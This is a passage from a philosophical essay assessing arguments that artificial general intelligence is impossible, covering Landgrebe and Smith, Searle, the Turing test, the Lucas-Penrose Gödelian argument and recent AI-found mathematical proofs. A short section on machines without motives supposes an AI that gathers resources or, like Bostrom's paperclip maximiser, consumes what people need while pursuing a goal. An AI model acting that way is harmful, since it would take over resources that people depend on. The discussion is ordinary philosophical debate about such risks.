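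The success of language models has weakened all three reasons. These models take thousands of earlier words into account, so their replies need not depend only on the last remark. They also regularly infer what a text leaves unsaid, as in the story of the burned hamburger. On variety, Landgrebe and Smith argued in 2024 that after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy. They are right, since 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn would allow a trillion conversations after four turns. But Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and programs trained on a tiny fraction of them play better than people. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that the rules of Go never change, but then the difficulty lies in how conversation changes, and the number of possibilities is not enough to establish it.

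In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging written messages. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a three-party version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it had been instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. With the same instructions, the figure for Meta's Llama 3.1 was 56%, which was not significantly different from chance. Judges chose GPT-4o, without a persona, 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, at 23%. Since a much more capable model did no better than ELIZA, the judges were probably responding to style as well as ability.

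Landgrebe and Smith did not move the goalposts after this result. Their 2019 paper had already rejected Turing's own version of the test as a criterion for AGI, and set four stricter conditions:

- The machine can converse convincingly for any length of time, without the other person having to make the special effort that people make with machines.
- It takes part as people normally do, and does not merely react to questions.
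- The conversation is spoken.
- The machine can see the other person and respond to gestures and expressions.

A five-minute typed conversation meets none of these conditions in full, but the result still counts against their reasons for pessimism. They argued in their paper that machines struggle even with the opening remark of a conversation, and that nobody had come close to emulating dialogue. Because programs can now talk aloud and respond to live video, the first two conditions matter most. In a better test, people would talk with a machine over a period of weeks, and either side could start a conversation.

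### Does understanding matter after all?

In a 2024 reply to their critics, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that language models have no intelligence because they do not understand the prompts they receive or the text they produce. The models only compute the most likely sequence of symbols. They also said that machines have no intentional states because they are not conscious, and that it is a mistake to attribute intelligence to a computer on the basis of its output.

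These reasons are like Searle's, and they would apply however well a model talked. Searle conceded that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit a robot with intentionality if it behaved just like a person, until we learned that it was running a program.

Landgrebe and Smith still maintain their claim about behaviour, though. In the same reply they say that chatbots cannot respond to genuinely new situations or sustain a conversation that meets demanding psychological needs. They add that nobody can engineer a machine to look after young children in a playground, or to silence a heckler with a witty remark. Experiments can test these claims, and a machine that did these things would refute them even if it understood nothing. If a machine coped well enough, it would be an AGI by their own definition, and they could no longer argue that AGI is impossible because machines lack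 understanding.

### Must a model resemble what it models?

Simon has a related objection. He takes Landgrebe and Smith to claim that a logic system, such as a computer program, can adequately model only another logic system, and he thinks this confuses the model with what it represents. A program does not have to be a complex system to model one, just as a map of a mountain does not have to be steep.

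His examples include the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The rules are simple and fixed, but they can produce intricate patterns. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such programs mimic only some aspects of a complex system's output. They compare the programs with Penrose's tilings, which follow simple rules but never repeat periodically. They say that ChatGPT's output resembles that of a human mind, but that this does not make ChatGPT a complex system.

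Simon can accept that last point, because he does not claim that a good model must be a complex system. The reply would refute the claim that a simulated storm is wet. To answer Simon, Landgrebe and Smith must show that the resemblance always fails in the respects that matter, and for this they rely on their general claim that nobody can model complex systems.

In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon also distinguishes two meanings of "emulating a brain". The first is producing a system of the same type, which he says does not require an adequate model of any brain. The second is reproducing a particular brain. He says that even if this is impossible, that would not show that brains are not computers. The chaos example in the first section supports this distinction.

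### Other kinds of artefact

Searle's conclusion is about programs, not machines in general. He says that machines can obviously think, because we are thinking machines ourselves. If engineers built an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours, it would think too. Perhaps other chemicals could also produce thought, which Searle regards as an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could occur without chlorophyll.

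Landgrebe and Smith deny that the brain is a machine. This is partly a matter of definition, since they use "machine" for logic systems that people design for a purpose. But they also say that we cannot engineer any other kind of complex system to produce a new form of intelligence. On their view, we could not build Searle's artificial brain because nobody could model what it had to do.

In *What is a machine?*, Schulz and Hastings accept that nobody can engineer a complete emulation of the brain. They suggest that people might instead make simple artefacts that copy themselves, vary and compete, so that intelligence could evolve without anyone designing it. They imagine an ancient civilisation, not based on carbon, that builds the first bacteria-like cells. Some of these drift to Earth in frozen matter and evolve into us. Schulz and Hastings define a machine as an artefact or anything that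 has evolved from one, so in this story human beings are machines. They think the story highly improbable, but an argument for impossibility has to exclude even improbable cases.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that no machine can evolve, because engineers build every machine from a model with a fixed phase space. This follows from their definition of a machine. But they accept that people can create intelligence without mathematics, by having children, and their argument leaves open whether people could also make something that is not a machine in their sense and then let it evolve.

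Landgrebe and Smith also concede that engineers do not always need a mathematical model. Their example is a tyre slowing a car or an aircraft by friction, for which they say there is no such model. They add that a machine must have a testing scheme, though not necessarily a mathematical one. This weakens premise B1, which requires a predictive model. If engineers can rely on tests for tyres, Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why engineers could never rely on tests for an AGI. Landgrebe and Smith might say that tests in an open environment are never representative, but that is a further argument.

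Saba, who also doubts that anyone can exclude new mathematics for all time, raises a similar difficulty. He recalls that the AI pioneer John McCarthy remarked that people can build systems they do not understand. A LISP program can rewrite itself as it runs, and Saba argues that no mathematical model captures such a program's behaviour, although an ordinary computer can execute it. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that every step still follows fixed rules, but a logic system must also be predictable, and fixed rules do not guarantee predictability.

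### Machines without motives

In *What Your Computer Can't Know* (2014), a review that discusses Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Searle argued that computers have no beliefs, desires or motives because they are not conscious, so we need not fear that they will decide to destroy us. Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, replied in *A Refutation of Searle on Bostrom* (2015), which Landgrebe and Smith list in their bibliography.

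Bostrom worries that a machine could harm people without malice. In his example, a machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible uses up everything people need. Chess programs already pursue victory effectively, although few people think they want to win. The Chinese Room argument allows that a program could behave exactly as if it had motives, so it gives no reason to think such a program would be harmless.

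Landgrebe and Smith also deny that machines can have a will. In their essay on Sam Harris, a neuroscientist who has warned that a superintelligent machine might treat people like ants, they argue that nobody can model the will mathematically and that it could not arise through machine evolution. In 2024 they added that seeking power requires a will. This is open to the same objection as Searle's argument, because a machine could gather resources as a step towards some goal without wanting anything. But unlike Searle, they also deny that machines could ever be capable enough to take over, and their reassurance depends mainly on this claim. They do not extend that reassurance to people's use of AI. In the Harris essay they warn of surveillance, manipulation through social media and state systems of social credit.

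## Penrose: Gödel's theorem and the limits of computation

Searle allowed that a program might one day say everything a person would say. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, denies this, as Landgrebe and Smith do, but he argues from Gödel's theorem. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), he argued that computation can never fully account for human cognition. *Penrose on Minds and Machines* (Tieszen 2009) traces his case from that book to *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The philosopher J. R. Lucas had made a similar argument in 1961.

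### The Gödelian argument

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, all precise enough for a machine to check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic can prove every truth about numbers.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, applies this to machines. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it has only a definite number of kinds of operation and of starting assumptions. Someone with enough paper could write down each operation as the application of a rule, and the record would be a formal proof. The arithmetical truths that a machine can produce are therefore the theorems of some formal system. The argument then runs as follows:

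1. Suppose that a formal system F captures our mathematical reasoning, so that F proves exactly those arithmetical statements that we can establish.
2. Gödel's method gives every formula and proof of F a number, which turns statements about what F proves into statements about numbers. This makes it possible to construct a sentence G(F) that says, in effect, "F does not prove this sentence".
3. If F proved G(F), it could also verify that proof. It would then prove that G(F) has a proof, which is the negation of G(F), and so F would be inconsistent.
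4. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F). This is just what G(F) says, so G(F) is true.
5. We can follow this reasoning and see that G(F) is true, although F cannot prove it.
6. So F does not capture our reasoning. The same steps work for any F, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

A defender of machines might add G(F) to F as a new axiom, but the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence of its own. Even a rule that adds such sentences endlessly leaves the system incomplete. Alan Turing had objected that a person can beat only one machine at a time this way, and that another machine could supply the missing answer. Lucas replied that the issue was whether any single machine could be the same as a mind, not whether minds are superior to machines. He compared the argument to a game in which his opponent specifies a machine and he finds something it cannot do. The Internet Encyclopedia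 of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* quotes Lucas's later description of the argument as "a schema for constructing a disproof", not a knock-down proof.

### Can we know that F is consistent?

The weak point is step 5. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G(F) is true if F is consistent, and F can prove this conditional statement too. By Gödel's second theorem, F cannot prove its own consistency. We therefore have an advantage over F only if we can know that it is consistent, and even great logicians have been wrong about consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902.

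Penrose replies that mathematicians make mistakes but can correct them, and that their underlying competence is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. He first concludes that no system we could know to be sound captures our reasoning. A system F might still capture it if F were sound but we could not know that it was. Penrose tries to rule this out by arguing that we would recognise F's axioms as true and its rules as valid, because we could hardly be relying on rules that seem to us "fundamentally dubious".

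In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) grants that our reasoning is sound. He points out, however, that F might be a simulation of an entire brain that takes in a statement and eventually answers "yes", rather than a system like those in logic textbooks. Logicians can always find an equivalent set of axioms and rules, but the rules might be as complicated as the simulation, and we could not tell by examining them that they were valid. Nor could we discover by introspection which system we are. Brain research might tell us, but we would then be using information from outside F, and no contradiction would follow. Neural networks illustrate the objection, since nobody can establish by inspecting a network's billions of parameters that it will never endorse a false theorem.

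*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that Chalmers considers much better and says most commentators missed. Suppose I am F. I know that I am sound, so F must be sound, and so must F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F". I can therefore see that G(F′) is true. But F′ describes everything I can work out on this supposition, and F′ cannot prove G(F′), so I am not F. This version does not require examining F's rules.

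Chalmers thinks that the fault lies in the claim "I know that I am sound". Adapting a result by the logician Martin Löb, he shows that complete certainty of one's own consistency leads to contradiction even in a being that is not a computer. The being only has to know some arithmetic and be able to reason about its own beliefs:

- Let G be the sentence "I do not believe G".
- If the being believed G, it would believe that it believed G. It would also believe that it did not, because that is what G says. Its beliefs would be inconsistent.
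- The being can work this out. It therefore knows that if it is consistent, it does not believe G, and so G is true.
- If it is also certain that it is consistent, it concludes that G is true. It now believes G, and its beliefs are inconsistent.

The certainty alone produces the contradiction, so the contradiction gives no reason to deny that we are computers. In a 1996 response to his critics, Penrose said that he needed such certainty only for statements that a particular computation never ends, not for beliefs about beliefs. This restriction would exclude the sentence G in Chalmers's example, but Penrose's own argument still depends on the supposition "I am F", which is not a statement of that kind either.

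The Gödelian argument shows only that if a formal system captures our mathematical reasoning, we cannot prove by that reasoning alone both that the system captures it and that the system is consistent. This does not rule out an AGI.

### Physics beyond computation

If mathematical insight is not computation, some process in the brain must do what no computer can. Penrose finds no such process in known physics, because a computer can approximate its equations to any desired accuracy, and he does not think randomness alone would help. He therefore proposes a change to quantum mechanics.

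In standard quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several positions. The superposition develops smoothly until a measurement leaves one position, apparently at random. Penrose suggests that this "collapse" is a physical event caused by gravity. A superposition would last for about ħ/E, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the superposed arrangements of mass. Superpositions with larger differences would therefore collapse sooner. He also suggests that the outcome depends on something no algorithm could reproduce, rather than on chance. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that the process occurs in microtubules, protein tubes inside neurons.

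Such effects would be hard to sustain in the brain, because heat disturbs superpositions. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that superpositions in microtubules would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. A neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire, ten billion times longer. Hameroff and his colleagues disputed Tegmark's assumptions and calculated much longer times. Physicists also have no accepted theory of quantum gravity, let alone one in which collapse is non-computable. Chalmers adds that anyone who rejects the Gödelian argument has little reason to expect non-computable physics. He also finds it no easier to see why quantum events in microtubules should produce consciousness than why computation should.

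Penrose distinguishes four views of awareness:

- **A:** All thinking is computation, and carrying out the right computation produces awareness.
- **B:** Awareness comes from the brain's physical action. A computer can simulate this action, but the simulation does not produce awareness.
- **C:** Awareness comes from physical action that no computer can even simulate properly.
- **D:** No science can explain awareness.

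Searle's view is B and Penrose's is C. Landgrebe and Smith are closest to C, but for a different reason. Penrose thinks no program could reproduce what the brain does, whereas they think nobody could ever find such a program. Their argument also requires no new physics. They hold that everything in the brain obeys the four known forces, and say in a footnote that future changes in particle physics would not affect their argument. Penrose's account, by contrast, would fail if all the physics relevant to the brain turned out to be computable.

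Penrose thinks that mathematicians' insight exceeds any algorithm, whereas Landgrebe and Smith think that human mathematics is too weak to describe even a parrot looking for food.

### How reviewers connect the book with Penrose

According to Hawley's *The Robots Are Coming* (2022), Landgrebe and Smith discuss Lucas, Penrose, Searle and others just after replying to a later argument by Chalmers. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate it, and that doing so will give us AGI. Landgrebe and Smith answer that living things, unlike machines, produce their own energy-carrying molecules to survive and reproduce. They say nobody can model even a single-celled archaeon, in which more than 100,000 biomolecules interact. Hawley links their book to Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* rather than to Penrose's work, calling it "a sort of spiritual descendent" of Dreyfus's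 book.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous reviewer says that the book's denial that the brain is a Turing machine is reminiscent of both Dreyfus and *Shadows of the Mind*. The free extract omits the passage on Penrose, and neither review reports what that passage concludes, so any comparison must rest on what the two sides say elsewhere.

The Astral Codex Ten reviewer explains the link with Penrose through computability. Programs can be put in a numbered list, but the functions from whole numbers to whole numbers cannot, so most of these functions have no program that computes them. This proves that non-computable functions exist, but not that the brain uses one. Penrose tries to show that it does with Gödel's theorem. Landgrebe and Smith do not need to show this, so their argument resembles Penrose's mainly in its conclusion.

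In support of Landgrebe and Smith, the reviewer notes that biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, but as of 2023 nobody could model its behaviour. The reviewer still judges that they rest very strong conclusions on "strong but leaky propositions", because it is still an open question whether some future mathematics could fully model complex systems.

### What kind of impossibility?

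Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three senses of "impossible":

- **Technical:** present technology cannot do it. Their example is controlled nuclear fusion that yields more energy than it consumes.
- **Physical:** it would break the laws of physics. They say that no swimmer can make progress in a highly viscous fluid.
- **Mathematical:** a precisely stated problem has no solution, for reasons of mathematics alone. They mention an analytical solution to the n-body problem, which concerns several bodies moving under one another's gravity, and the halting problem, which asks for a program that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop.

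They mean the word mainly in the mathematical sense. But it matters exactly what a theorem excludes, because in their examples one method fails and another succeeds. The swimming theorem applies only to strokes that look the same in reverse, like a scallop opening and closing its shell, so bacteria can still swim by rotating corkscrew-shaped tails. No general formula solves the n-body problem, but space agencies calculate the paths of their probes step by step, accurately enough to land on Mars.

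The halting problem is different because Turing's proof covers every possible program. Suppose a program H could always correctly predict whether a given program will stop. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H's prediction about D would be wrong, so H cannot exist.

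In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher who is Smith's colleague at Buffalo, objects that Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof about complex systems. He distinguishes an "epistemic cannot" (we know of no mathematical methods for modelling complex systems) from a "logical cannot" (there can be no such methods). He argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert the logical version but give evidence only for the epistemic one.

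Their earlier papers support his reading. In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith wrote that modelling dialogue was beyond what is possible "given our current mathematics", and they limited their claim in the same way in their 2021 paper. In the book they expect mathematicians to discover new types of models, but not the revolution that AGI would require. Rapaport doubts that their survey of even the existing methods is complete. They list three types of computable logic, and he adds three more, including one that AI researchers at his and Smith's university have worked on for about 40 years.

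Rapaport also argues that an imperfect emulation might be enough. Human abilities vary, and an AGI only needs to fall within their range. It could get similar results in a different way, just as a balloonist can fly without calculating the path of every atom in the balloon. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

Landgrebe and Smith replied in 2024 that perfection plays no role in their argument. They said that we do not understand how a parrot masters a new situation, so we have no idea how to emulate intelligence "at any level of exactness". Rapaport had asked what turbulence has to do with cognition, and they answered that blood flows turbulently through the brain's vessels and that the spread of electric currents in the brain also has features of turbulence. The turbulence would matter only if thinking depended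 on its details. A person can add seven and five correctly every time even though their blood never flows in quite the same way twice.

The reply also changes the kind of impossibility that Landgrebe and Smith claim. In their book, they say that what is mathematically impossible does not depend on shortcomings of human brains. In 2024 they attributed the restriction to the "almost certainly biological" foundations of our mathematical skills, which allow us to describe only regularities. This claim about human brains may be true, but nobody has proved it the way Turing proved that the halting problem is unsolvable. The claim also leaves open whether a machine could find mathematics that people cannot.

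### Machines that prove new theorems

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, November 2026) reports that further computer checks also confirmed it.

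Twelve days after the release, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem. The question is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. The solution constructs a counterexample, so the answer is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

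Neither result refutes the Gödelian step. A proof in Lean is a derivation in a formal system, and if that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence it cannot prove. Lucas expected machines to outdo people in nearly all respects and claimed only that each machine would miss at least one truth that a mind can see. The Riemann hypothesis belongs to the class of statements Penrose singled out in 1996, because it is equivalent to the claim that a certain search for a counterexample never ends. Machines can evidently establish very hard truths of this class, but one exception for each machine is enough for the argument.

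The results weaken Penrose's broader claim that mathematical understanding in general depends on something non-computable. If he were right, one would expect machines to do poorly at research mathematics long before they reached their own Gödel sentences. Nobody has yet produced a theorem that people can prove but machines cannot, even in principle.

The difficulty is more direct for Landgrebe and Smith, who have argued that an algorithm cannot find novel solutions to problems it has not encountered before, and that chatbots can respond only to prompts related to their training material. Neither the proof of the Riemann hypothesis nor the counterexample was in any training data, because nobody had found them. Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis, although Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) as saying that "Claude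 far outpaced me near the finish line". The counterexample is clearer evidence against their view, because the model found the argument itself.

Landgrebe and Smith could answer that proving a theorem is a familiar kind of task even when the theorem is new, and that mathematics has fixed rules and a reliable way to check answers. This is a fair point, and success in mathematics does not show that a machine could look after children in a playground. They could also appeal to Scheler's definition, which requires a sudden solution without trial and error, but this would disqualify much of the best human mathematics. Andrew Wiles, for example, worked for years on Fermat's Last Theorem and then had to repair a gap in his proof.

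The new results make it riskier to predict what mathematics will never achieve, particularly when the prediction rests on the limits of human mathematicians. But they do not supply the mathematics that Landgrebe and Smith say AGI would need. Both problems had exact statements, whereas nobody has turned "model the brain" into a problem with a definite answer.
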